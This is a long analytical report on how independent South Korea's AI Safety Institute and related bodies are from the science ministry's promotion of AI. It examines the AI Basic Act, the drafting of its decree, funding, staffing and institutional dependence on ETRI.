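# Independence of South Korea's AI safety bodies from the state's promotion of AI

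## South Korea's AI bodies and what independence means

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) is responsible for growing the country's AI industry. It also enforces the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on AI, and oversees the research institute that houses the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI). Korea AISI's publicly funded researchers study and test the risks of AI systems, so they look for faults in products that the ministry is supposed to promote.

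In September 2026, Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly, argued that being part of a larger laboratory makes it harder for the institute to recruit specialists and evaluate AI independently. Lee wants the law to give the institute its own budget and control over its personnel, according to Kim Dong-won's article *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026) on the technology news site ZDNet Korea.

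### The bodies

Reorganisations between 2008 and 2017 created the science ministry in its present form by merging a science policy agency with a communications regulator. AI policy went to the communications side, according to Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, is also a deputy prime minister and answers to the President and the prime minister. A standing committee of the National Assembly oversees the ministry, but Park finds that fights over broadcasting crowd out the committee's technical work. Eleven of its twenty members are former journalists, and three have experience in science or technology.

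The President chairs the National AI Strategy Committee. The committee deliberates and decides on AI policy, and the science ministry carries it out, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The committee is not a safety watchdog. In February 2026 it and the ministry jointly issued an action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The committee can also push the ministry on regulation. Park describes an item in the plan that requires the ministry to work on amending the AI Basic Act. In November 2026 the committee adopted a common framework for all future AI legislation, covering both promotion and regulation, as Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*.

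The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is a large government-funded laboratory that answers to the science ministry through a research council. Its organisation chart lists the AI Safety Institute beside two AI research laboratories and a division for commercialising technology.

Korea AISI is small. Its evaluation office has seven people. One works on law and norms, and the other six test whether advanced models can assist a cyberattack or supply dangerous biological information, and whether a user can get around the developer's safeguards. The institute belongs to ETRI, and its director, Kim Myung-joo, came from a university post in information security.

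The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) is South Korea's data protection authority. It can investigate and fine organisations that misuse personal data, including data that goes into AI systems. It sits under the prime minister, outside the science ministry, and the data protection law requires it to work independently.

### How the arrangement came about

- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, leaders from South Korea, Britain and eight other nations adopted a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The science ministry presented the new institute as a follow-up, The Korea Times (2024) reported.
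- 12 November 2024: the science ministry announced Kim Myung-joo's appointment for three years, until 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*.
- 27 November 2024: Korea AISI opened in Pangyo, just south of Seoul.
- 26 December 2024: the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. In its statement on the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the safety institute and support for the AI industry among the law's main contents.
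- 1 October 2025: the science minister gained the rank of deputy prime minister.
- 22 January 2026: the AI Basic Act took effect. Changes to the presidential AI committee, which the Assembly had passed on 30 December, took effect the same day, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

The institute was thus at work before the Act gave it a basis in law.

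### Promotion, enforcement and technical evaluation

Promotion means using public money, infrastructure and favourable rules to help an industry grow. The AI Basic Act devotes a whole chapter to it, and the contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes articles on business start-ups, AI clusters, data centres and help with the cost of using AI products. The ministry's spending plans for 2027 set aside more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won for AI safety and trust, a 224-fold gap. Park Jong-jin (2026) reported this in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, using figures that a lawmaker had obtained. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because computing infrastructure costs far more than a team of testers, but promotion almost certainly takes up more of the ministry's business than safety does.

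The AI Basic Act also makes the science ministry responsible for enforcement, which means checking whether a company has obeyed a rule and imposing consequences if it has not.

Technical evaluation is the attempt to find out what an AI system can do and how it fails, usually by running it under controlled conditions. The evaluator reports the findings, and somebody else decides what to do about them. Kim Myung-joo described Korea AISI this way in an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, saying that the institute supplies evidence but neither permits nor halts the release of a model. Companies and the government decide whether to release the model or restrict some of its functions.

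Such a body needs independence even if it cannot harm anyone directly. A hospital laboratory treats no patients, but if its director softens a result, the doctor makes the wrong decision in good faith. An AI evaluator's superiors can similarly influence a release decision they do not make, by steering the evaluator towards easy tests or uncontroversial models, delaying its report until the product is on sale, or keeping the team too small to do the difficult work.

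Interference of this kind is also harder to spot than interference with a regulator. A fine leaves a paper trail and the company can challenge it in court, but nobody can appeal when a test is never run. Korea AISI has already evaluated models in the government's programme to build home-grown foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses), so the state sponsored the models and also paid the body that tested them.

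There is a reasonable case for keeping evaluators close to government. They need expensive computing equipment and the attention of the officials who will act on their results, and both are easier to get from inside government. A fully detached institute that nobody listens to would not make AI any safer. But this case does not require giving a minister the power to change or delay evaluators' findings.

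### Conflicts between duties

An organisation has a conflict of interest when doing one of its duties well makes another harder. If the law assigns both duties to one body, that body has a dual mandate. The first article of South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET English translation, 2025) states that the Act's purpose is to protect human rights and dignity while "strengthening national competitiveness".

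An official can sincerely want both to promote AI and to make it safe. Bae wrote in September 2026 that the country should press the accelerator boldly on AI research and industrial use but have brakes that work, according to Park Jong-jin's *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (2026). These aims are compatible as general policy, but they conflict in particular cases, for example when a model the ministry has paid for gets a bad test result a week before launch.

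This differs from personal corruption, where an official trades a decision for a bribe, shares or the promise of a job. Asset declarations and criminal law are sensible remedies for corruption, but they don't address a dual mandate, because even an honest official who takes both duties seriously will feel pulled between them.

The pressure of a dual mandate comes from the state's own goals and would remain even without lobbying. This also distinguishes it from industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, often because they provide its information and later hire its staff. The two can reinforce each other, since a ministry that counts an industry's success as its own will find the industry's arguments persuasive.

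A ministry may also want to extend its own authority, which can lead it to regulate more. Park argues that the science ministry chose a broad AI law modelled on the EU's partly to take jurisdiction from rival agencies. Park infers this from the ministry's history and from personal dealings with it, and concedes that public pressure to legislate quickly also played a part. If Park is right, a ministry that promotes an industry will not always regulate it as little as possible.

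Ministry grants paid for the research in Park's article, and Park holds a position at the presidential AI committee, whose plans the article discusses. Park discloses both conflicts of interest and still criticises the ministry severely. A conflict of interest gives readers a reason to check work more carefully, but it does not show that the work is bad.

### Independence from ministers, industry and a host

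An evaluator may be free from one kind of outside direction but open to another, so calling it "independent" means little without saying from whom.

An evaluator's independence from ministers depends on whether politicians can choose a compliant director, cut the budget after an awkward report or stop its publication. To be independent from industry, it must also not need companies' money, staff or goodwill. Goodwill is a serious problem for Korea AISI. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told Kim Dong-won that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, and named guaranteed access to models as a task still ahead. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access has an obvious reason not to offend the developers who grant it.

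The director's other goals also bring the institute closer to industry. Kim Myung-joo wants a secure testing facility that South Korean companies can share, says that domestic evaluation should not add to companies' burdens, and hopes to help private evaluation firms grow. These aims are defensible, and some would probably improve safety. But they also serve the industry, and they show that an evaluator can make promotion part of its job without an order from a minister.

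Independence from a host organisation is easier to overlook. A host may control hiring, pay, purchasing and office space, and may have its own research interests. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page links job applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. If ETRI's hiring rules suit a telecommunications laboratory better than a team of AI testers, the testing suffers even if nobody intended to weaken it.

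Reducing one kind of dependence can increase another. Moving Korea AISI from ETRI into the ministry would end its dependence on ETRI but put it more directly under the minister. Charging companies for tests would make it rely less on the state budget but more on those companies.

### Formal and practical independence

Formal independence is protection from outside direction under a law or a body's own statutes, while practical independence is the freedom from such direction that the body shows in its decisions.

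The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi developed the best-known measure of formal independence in a 2002 article on European regulators, adapting earlier work on central banks. Gilardi groups an agency's legal rules under five headings: the status of its head, the status of its management board, its relationship with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its regulatory powers. He scores each rule from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence), averages the scores under each heading, and then averages the five results. Longer fixed terms for the head score higher, and a three-year term like the one at Korea AISI would score near the bottom for term length.

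The index makes agencies comparable, but an average can mislead. An agency that scores 1 under four headings and 0 for the status of its head averages 0.8, which looks excellent. Yet a minister who can dismiss the head at will may easily be able to undo the other protections.

The OECD gives more weight to conduct. Its 2017 guidance on protecting regulators from undue influence covers clarity of role, transparency and accountability, financial independence, the independence of leaders, and staff behaviour. The OECD also notes that pressure tends to rise around events such as the appointment of a new head or the negotiation of a budget. In a 2007 comparison of European regulators, Martino Maggetti found that formal independence, the kind set out in statute, was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

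In June 2026, Lee Na-yeon reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that Korea AISI would gradually release the evaluation results it had kept private since its launch. This would help outsiders check the institute's work. But if the releases depend only on the institute's own policy, a later director or an unhappy superior can reverse it.

### Six questions for any safety body

Both frameworks are for regulators, whose main product is a binding decision. An evaluator's main product is a finding, so its choice of tests and its right to publish deserve separate attention. Six questions cover the ground:

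1. Who appoints the body's head, and who can dismiss that person?
2. Who controls its money and staff?
3. Who chooses what it works on?
4. Who decides what it publishes, and when?
5. What legal powers does it have, for example to demand documents or access to a product?
6. Who can overrule it?

An invented Toy Testing Office sits inside a trade ministry that promotes toy exports. The trade minister appoints its director and can dismiss them at any time. The ministry sets the budget each year, but the office hires its own staff. The director chooses which toys to test and buys them in ordinary shops. The ministry sees each report thirty days before publication and may comment but not change the text. The office cannot order a recall, and the ministry is free to ignore its results.

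On paper, the office is fairly independent of toy makers but weakly protected against the minister. Its control over tests and reports helps, but a director who wants to keep the job may use that control timidly. Its lack of legal powers matters less because anybody can buy a toy. But an AI evaluator can't buy an unreleased model, so without a legal right of access it must ask the developer.

Suppose the office has published four reports that embarrassed exporters the ministry favours, and each time the director kept the post and the budget held steady. The office has shown a good deal of independence in practice, but its statute is as weak as before, and the next minister could still dismiss the director.

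## How the AI Basic Act gives one ministry promotion and enforcement

South Korea was the first country to combine a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and regulations in one statute, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). ITIF, a Washington think tank, considers the regulations too blunt. The science ministry drafts the detailed rules that determine how strict the Act is in practice.

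The ministry deliberately combined promotion and regulation in the Act. Sangchul Park describes this as a way to pass it quickly, since groups with opposing interests would each find something to support. According to Park, officials have hinted that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion, and accepted regulation because they needed the support of civic groups and progressive lawmakers. The ministry also tried to include a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body that advises on rights, called for the principle's removal in 2023, and the National Assembly removed it before passing the Act.

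### Promotion duties and enforcement powers

The Act's promotion chapter now has seventeen articles, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list. The table lists the main promotion duties beside the ministry's enforcement powers, but the entries in each row do not correspond to each other.

| Promotion | Enforcement |
|---|---|
| Support the development and safe use of AI technology (Article 13) | Confirm whether a product is high-impact AI (Article 33) |
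| Make policy on training data (Article 15) | Investigate suspected violations (Article 40) |
| Give small and medium-sized firms special support (Article 17) | Order a company to correct or suspend what it is doing (Article 40) |
| Carry out policy on AI data centres (Article 25) | Impose fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000 (Article 43) |

The AI Basic Act imposes the most duties on companies that supply high-impact AI. In CSET's translation, the term covers systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed field, such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring or lending. These companies must manage their systems' risks, explain the results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records. They must also try to assess each system's effect on people's fundamental rights, but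 the ministry cannot punish them for skipping this assessment.

Companies must also tell users that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content. Developers of the largest systems must manage safety risks and report to the ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

The fines are low enough for a big developer to pay easily, at 30 million won, so the power to suspend a service is probably the more effective threat.

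The most recent amendments added to the Act's promotion measures. According to Shin & Kim's summary, the changes due on 21 July 2026 include help with the cost of AI products, a procedure for using a state venture fund to back AI start-ups, and rules for setting up AI research institutes. Public bodies must also give AI products priority consideration when they buy goods and services. The draft decree extends this preference to products that the Korea AI Software Industry Association has confirmed as using AI. The confirmation does not cover safety. None of the changes in the summary adds an enforcement power.

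The ministry's AI Safety and Trust Policy Division handled the decree. The division comes under the director of AI policy, so the staff who work on safety rules are separate from those who promote AI only at a fairly low level.

### A complaint about hiring software

Maru is an invented company whose software scores job applications. A recruiter looks at the scores and decides whom to interview.

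Article 33 requires a company like Maru to review in advance whether its product is high-impact. If necessary, the company may ask the ministry to confirm its conclusion. If Maru decided that its software was not high-impact and never asked, the ministry might hear about the product only when somebody complained.

The Ministry of Science and ICT has 30 days to answer Maru's request and can extend that once by another 30, under its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The minister can choose whether to set up a committee of specialists to advise.

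The Act names hiring as a high-impact field, but Park reports that the ministry's guideline covers only fully automated hiring. A recruiter makes the final choice at Maru's customers, so the ministry says Maru's system is not high-impact. That answer is reasonable under the guideline, but under the Act alone an official could just as reasonably have decided the opposite, because a recruiter with two thousand applications may never open the ones with low scores.

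Maru is now free of the high-impact duties, so it has no reason to appeal. The rejected applicant was not part of the procedure and may never learn of it. Article 33 does not provide for an appeal, though it leaves the details of the procedure to the decree. South Korea's general administrative law allows people to challenge official decisions before an appeals commission or a court, but an applicant would have to show a legal interest in a letter the ministry sent to someone else.

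Under the ministry's guidelines, an employer that buys the software is a "user" of AI and has no duties under the Act. Park's analysis of a similar case shows that even if the software were high-impact, the duty to protect users would mainly protect the employer. The job applicant is an "affected person", whom the Act mentions only in connection with the voluntary impact assessment. The guideline on company duties also recommends considering affected people, but Park sees no basis for this in the statute.

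**The applicant complains to the ministry.** Article 40 lets the ministry investigate when it finds or suspects a violation or receives a complaint, but for now it investigates only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Officials would have to decide whether one unfair rejection is serious enough. They would also have to reconsider their own ministry's earlier answer to Maru that the high-impact duties did not apply, because Maru can hardly have broken those duties if that answer stands.

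**The ministry closes the case or acts.** If it found a violation, it could order Maru to fix the software and could eventually impose a fine, and Maru could contest both. If it declined to investigate, the applicant would have a harder time contesting that decision, because courts are generally more willing to review a regulator's action than to order it to investigate.

The applicant might do better under data protection law, which the PIPC enforces. Yang Seung-yeop notes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) that this law gives people rights to consent and to information where AI uses their data.

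A court could also reject the ministry's reading, but only if someone brings a suitable case. The guidelines do not bind judges, and Park thinks the Act's wording fits employers like Maru's customers better than it fits software resellers.

### How the ministry drafted the rules

The Act leaves much of its detail to an enforcement decree, which the ministry drafts and the Cabinet reviews. Ministerial notices and guidelines rank below the decree, and the ministry can change them more easily. The rule that only fully automated hiring counts is in a guideline.

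The ministry set up a task force of about 80 experts in January 2025 and divided the drafting of the guidelines among public agencies and a standards body. The National Information Society Agency drafted the guideline on high-impact AI, and Korea AISI drafted the one on the safety of the largest systems. The institute helped write guidance for the developers whose models it may later test.

Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that in April 2025 the ministry told small companies and start-ups that the decree might allow exceptions to investigations. One start-up representative feared that a malicious complaint could tie up a company without a legal team. Another participant wanted precise criteria, since vague exceptions would leave too much to officials' discretion. The ministry hoped to finish the decree by the end of June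 but took until January 2026.

The ministry presented a draft to the presidential AI committee on 8 September 2025 and released draft notices and guidelines on 17 September. It consulted other authorities, including the PIPC, the drug safety ministry and the financial and nuclear regulators. The formal comment period on the decree ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December, as Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported. The ministry says it heard from industry, civic groups and experts before and during this period.

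The November draft let the ministry decline to investigate, for example when it already had enough evidence or when a complaint had an improper purpose. These grounds closely match what the start-ups had worried about in April.

On 21 December the Human Rights Commission sent the ministry eight objections, which fifteen civil society groups endorsed in the *Korea CSO Joint Statement* of 29 December 2025. The commission wanted the ministry to:

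- specify the high-impact fields in the decree, and include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- protect affected people such as job applicants, patients and borrowers
- narrow the exclusion for defence and national security
- apply the safety duties to models trained with a tenth of the proposed amount of computation
- make companies keep documents for ten years instead of five, and turn a duty to try to cooperate into a duty to cooperate
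- strengthen impact assessments and allow public bodies to request the related documents
- delete the exceptions to investigations, because the Act had not authorised the ministry to create any
- include human rights experts in the presidential committee and in the drafting of guidelines.

The ministry held an explanatory session on 24 December, two days after the comment period closed. The civil society groups inferred that the session was mainly for industry, but acknowledged that its discussions were not public. The government issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect.

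Park's account of the final rules shows few concessions to the commission since the November draft. The computation threshold did not change. The guidelines still treat employers and hospitals as users, although they recommend some attention to affected people.

The final decree weakened the rule on when foreign companies must appoint a domestic representative. The draft required one if the authorities requested data from the company after an incident. According to Park, the final decree replaced that condition with a history of fines under the Act, which a company can hardly acquire while the ministry has suspended fines. Foreign companies with large sales or many Korean users must still appoint a representative.

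Some AI-generated files carry a marker that only a computer can read. The chair of the National Assembly's science committee wanted a stricter rule and told the ministry to require at least one visible or audible notice as well. The final decree includes that requirement.

### Decisions that promotion could have influenced

The safety duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a broad and significant risk. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached the computation threshold, and probably only a few American ones had.

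The ministry cited the American standard as its reason for setting the training threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the number California uses. The Human Rights Commission preferred the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The higher number would suit a ministry that wanted to spare domestic developers, so the choice is consistent with a promotion motive but doesn't prove one. Park objects instead that training computation alone is a poor measure, because a model's abilities now also depend on how much computation it uses when it runs.

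The ministry decided to treat employers, banks and hospitals as users, which frees a large part of the economy from obligations under the Act. Park attributes the decision to concern about the burden on industry as a whole.

However, the ministry moved many of those obligations onto developers and resellers, so this does not simply favour AI companies. CCIA (2025), a lobby group for American technology companies, had asked for separate duties for developers and for the businesses that build AI into their services, and wanted "user" to mean only the final recipient of the service. Korean start-ups had complained that an AI video-editing company would have to label its output while the film producer that used it would have no duty to the audience. The final rules largely kept that arrangement. Shin & Kim explain that a business that merely uses generated material in its own content counts as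 a user.

If promotion influenced this decision, it was probably the promotion of AI use across the economy, which is also one of the ministry's statutory duties.

The presidential AI committee wants amendments that would protect "affected persons" and divide responsibility more clearly among developers, distributors and businesses that use AI. It has also asked the ministry to lighten several burdens on companies.

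Medical software, nuclear plants, self-driving cars and autonomous ships are exempt from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. The exemptions avoid double regulation and leave another authority in charge of safety, so they are weak evidence of a conflict between promotion and enforcement.

The security agencies gain more than the AI industry from the Act's exclusion for defence and national security. In the parliamentary debate of December 2024, the lawmaker Kim Yong-min objected that a presidential decree could define the exclusion so broadly that it covered everything, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The draft decree later allowed the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the police to decide which systems qualify.

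The restriction to fully automated systems is harder to justify. A product can avoid the high-impact category by having a human approve its recommendations, even if that person rarely disagrees with them. The ministry has said that few uses of AI apart from highly automated cars currently qualify as high-impact and that the rules are meant for future risks. But software already helps employers sort job applications, and the National Assembly included hiring in the Act.

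In November 2025 the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year in which it would not impose fines. By January the pause also covered investigations, except in serious cases. The law was new, its guidance was late and complicated, and companies had one day between the final decree and the start of their duties. These are good reasons to delay fines, but weaker reasons to delay investigations, because the ministry could investigate and explain what was wrong without imposing a penalty, and would learn which rules were failing.

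The pause began on 22 January 2026 and will last until at least 22 January 2027. The announcements set a minimum length but no end date, so the ministry can extend it.

### Guidance and enforcement since January 2026

The ministry has mainly published guidance in the Act's first year. In January it issued five guidelines, on transparency, safety, the definition of high-impact AI, company duties and impact assessments. On 21 August, government departments jointly published national AI ethics principles, which state shared values for developing and using AI.

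On the day the Act took effect, the ministry opened a support desk for companies at the Korea AI Software Industry Association. Digital Today reported that consultations are normally confidential, and that the desk aims to answer simple questions within 72 hours and complex ones within 14 days. Confidentiality encourages companies to ask honest questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the desk interprets the Act generously. Companies may reasonably expect the ministry to stand by the desk's advice. The association is a poor place for the desk because it represents the companies seeking advice and, under the draft decree, would also confirm which products get preference in public purchasing.

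The ministry later formed a group of more than 40 experts to work on improving the Act. Civic groups, academic bodies, industry associations and the presidential committee nominated members, according to another Digital Today report. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (July 2026) still found problems with implementation.

The year's enforcement figures will be hard to interpret, because a ministry that investigates only serious cases will open few investigations whether or not companies comply.

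### The charge of conflict and the ministry's answer

Civil society groups have complained of a bias towards industry since before the decree. In June 2025, five of them, including the Korean Progressive Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, criticised the new government for prioritising the promotion of AI, as reported in MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025). The fifteen groups that signed the December statement doubted that the ministry was willing to take their views seriously. They included People's Solidarity, the Digital Justice Network, the Institute for Digital Rights, and a committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun.

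Their complaint concerns the ministry's behaviour, and the December statement asks for different rules without asking for a different regulator. To become an argument about the dual mandate, it needs several premises:

1. The Act makes one ministry responsible for both promoting AI and enforcing the rules.
2. The ministry gives priority to promotion.
3. Strict enforcement sometimes gets in the way of promotion.
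4. The Act leaves the ministry enough discretion to act on its priorities.
5. The ministry has used this discretion to weaken protection.

The conclusion is that people harmed by AI cannot rely on the ministry to protect them.

Nobody seriously disputes that the ministry both promotes AI and enforces the Act. In a November release, the ministry said that it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating", in view of international trends and the growth of the domestic industry. In the same release, the minister presented the decree as a foundation for the country's ambition to be among the top three in AI.

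It is less clear whether enforcement conflicts with promotion. The ministry says that trust and growth go together and that it imposes the minimum necessary regulation. It plans to help pay for companies' safety certification and impact assessments, which would use promotion money to improve safety. But a suspension order immediately reduces a company's sales, while any gain in public trust comes later and mostly benefits other companies.

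The hiring case shows how much discretion the ministry has. It wrote the definition, answers requests for confirmation, decides which complaints to pursue and can extend the grace period.

The last premise is the most contested. Critics cite the treatment of employers and hospitals as users and the delay in fines, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. The ministry replies that it consulted widely, removed duplicate rules and gave companies time to prepare. It can also point out that both main parties supported the Act. Yang reads the Act as somewhat favouring promotion, so a ministry that does the same is arguably following the legislature's instructions.

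Industry has complained about the law too. Days after the vote, the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper on what it called the paradox of a promotion law that blocks industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. Complaints from both sides make it harder to claim that industry simply got what it wanted, but they don't make the ministry neutral, because companies would object to almost any new duty.

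The ministry's own statement alone shows that promotion influenced the rules as a whole. There is much less evidence that it influenced particular decisions. The best example is the exception for improper complaints, which appeared in the draft after start-ups raised the problem, but a regulator with no interest in promotion might also want to filter out malicious complaints.

The ministry's files would provide better evidence. A memo in which officials rejected the 10²⁵ threshold because it would catch Korean developers would show that promotion was the deciding factor, while a technical assessment of which models were dangerous would count against that. If the ministry also published its confirmations with reasons, outsiders could check whether it treated similar products alike, whether companies with ministry grants did better than others, and how often the minister ignored the specialist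 committee. They could also look for cases in which the ministry suspended a product whose development it had funded.

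## How the Korea AI Safety Institute depends on ETRI and the ministry

The director of Korea AISI answers to both ETRI and the science ministry, which supervises ETRI.

### Legal status

Under Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, as the National Assembly passed it in 2024, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute. The minister has no duty to do so, and could let the institute shrink or close without breaking the Act. Closure looks unlikely, because the institute represents South Korea in an international network of similar bodies. Still, the wording gives the director little to rely on in an argument over funding.

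The Act gives the institute a protective purpose. The OECD's summary of the Act describes the institute as a specialised body that protects citizens' lives, bodies and property from AI risks. The ministry's English statement on the vote placed the institute in a "promotion system", which is almost certainly a clumsy translation. The usual Korean term means the set of bodies that carry out a policy, and the ministry put the presidential AI committee under the same heading. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that the ministry saw the institute as a tool for industry.

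The enforcement decree contains the rules for designating and operating the institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*, which summarises the November 2025 draft. The ministry can therefore propose changes to those rules without a National Assembly vote.

Unlike ETRI, Korea AISI has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, employ people, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. The law on government-funded science institutes has an article on their corporate status, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list, but Article 12 of the AI Basic Act does not make the safety institute a corporation.

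In June 2026 Korea AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI under its own name. The signing took place at ETRI's Seoul office (Park Jong-jin, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). Such memoranda normally create no binding obligations, so the institute did not need legal personality to sign one. But a developer that wants an enforceable promise that testers will keep its model secret would normally need to get it from ETRI.

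In the Korean press, Kim Dong-won called the institute an affiliated institute of ETRI in September 2026 and a unit directly under ETRI in an October article. An affiliated institute can have considerable freedom to manage itself. ETRI's organisation list supports the October description, since it puts the institute among the laboratories.

### From the ministry down to the institute

The National Research Council of Science and Technology oversees about twenty government-funded laboratories, including ETRI. The science ministry supervises the council, the government appoints its chair, and vice-ministers sit on its board. The council chooses ETRI's president and evaluates ETRI's research and management.

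The law gives ETRI some protection from the officials above it by guaranteeing the laboratories autonomous management and regulating how their presidents are appointed and dismissed. These provisions may help ETRI's president resist a minister, but they don't help the director of Korea AISI resist ETRI's president, because the autonomy belongs to ETRI as a whole.

Bang Seung-chan, then ETRI's president, announced the search for the institute's first director at a press conference in June 2024. He hinted there that Ha Jung-woo might be a candidate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. Ha was running the AI innovation centre at Naver Cloud, part of a company that builds some of South Korea's best-known models. Bang was evidently open to having an industry executive in charge of testing, though the job went to an academic, Kim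 Myung-joo.

Kim has worked under a new ETRI president, Park Se-woong, since around the end of May 2026. Park wants to turn ETRI into an institute for national missions, with AI and digital transformation at the centre, as Song Yoon-seop (2026) reported in *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환”*.

A change in research funding supports Park's plan. ETRI's researchers used to compete for outside projects to cover their research costs and salaries. The government has abolished that system. It now pays salaries more directly and asks laboratories to plan and carry out mission projects. These "strategic research projects" have a 40% share at ETRI, according to *전략연구사업 비중 40%...임무형 R&D에 역량 집중* (Kim Young-jun, 2026).

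This probably makes ETRI less dependent on individual clients, including companies, and a researcher with a secure salary has less reason to please the sponsor of the next contract. But it also ties ETRI more closely to the state's priorities, which include winning the AI race, so AI testers at ETRI may face more political pressure.

The ministry sometimes acts without going through the council and ETRI. On 12 November 2026, the ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers in AI products, according to Kim Dong-won's interview with the director. The ministry also negotiates with foreign developers whose models the institute would like to test. Lee Na-yeon reported that the ministry itself signed the agreements with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and Anthropic in June. The institute's own memorandum with OpenAI built on one the ministry had signed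 in October 2025.

This help is valuable because a ministry can reach developers that a small laboratory cannot. It also gives the ministry influence over the institute's access to models. Officials who want a foreign developer to invest in South Korea may be reluctant to press it about a delayed test or upset it with an unflattering report. No such case has come to light, but the same ministry deals with developers on both investment and testing.

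### Money, staff and equipment

The institute began with borrowed staff. In October 2024 the government planned to open it with ten people from ETRI and others on loan from elsewhere, then hire about twenty more after 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The staff would work in policy, evaluation and technology divisions. Only eight people had come from ETRI by the launch. The plan was to reach 18 staff by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

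The institute's budget for 2026 is 8.9 billion won, or about $6 million. In October 2025 Kim Myung-joo expected a sharp increase for 2026 and planned to spend it on more testing and on partnerships with groups such as Scale AI (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Scale AI is an American company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025. More public money can therefore make the institute better equipped and, if spent this way, bring it closer to industry.

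| Year | Korea AISI | Science ministry's research budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 people from ETRI at the launch | 9.0 trillion won |
| 2025 | 18 people planned by January | 9.7 trillion won |
| 2026 | 8.9 billion won; 7 people in the evaluation office | 11.8 trillion won (proposed) |

The ministry's figures, from University of Seoul's *2026년도 R&D 예산 규모 및 전략* (2025), cover all its research, from space to biology, so AI spending is a closer comparison. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) reports that the government set aside 9.9 trillion won for AI projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as the year before. That is about 1,100 times the institute's budget, so the institute would be cheap to expand.

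The institute is also small within ETRI, probably accounting for 1 or 2% of its more than 2,000 employees and of its annual budget of several hundred billion won. ETRI's management cannot give such a small unit much attention, which may at least leave the institute's director free to work.

According to data that the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained from the ministry and the institute, the institute has five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models. It rents two of the servers from a private cloud company. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the institute probably has around forty, while the government plans to secure 260,000 for the country. Lee's office doubts that the institute can properly test models with trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or models without safeguards.

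The evidence that ETRI contributes to these shortages is stronger for staff than for servers. ETRI can obstruct hiring because applicants must go through its recruitment system. The number of servers depends mostly on state funding. Independence would give the director more control over that money but would not increase it, and even a fully independent institute with 8.9 billion won would have trouble buying enough chips.

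### ETRI as a developer of AI

ETRI builds the kind of technology that the institute tests. ETRI's webzine describes the training of a 100-billion-parameter model as part of a national project to strengthen AI competitiveness. One public agency supplied the data and another the computing power. ETRI expects the model to speed up the use of AI in manufacturing, medicine, education and culture.

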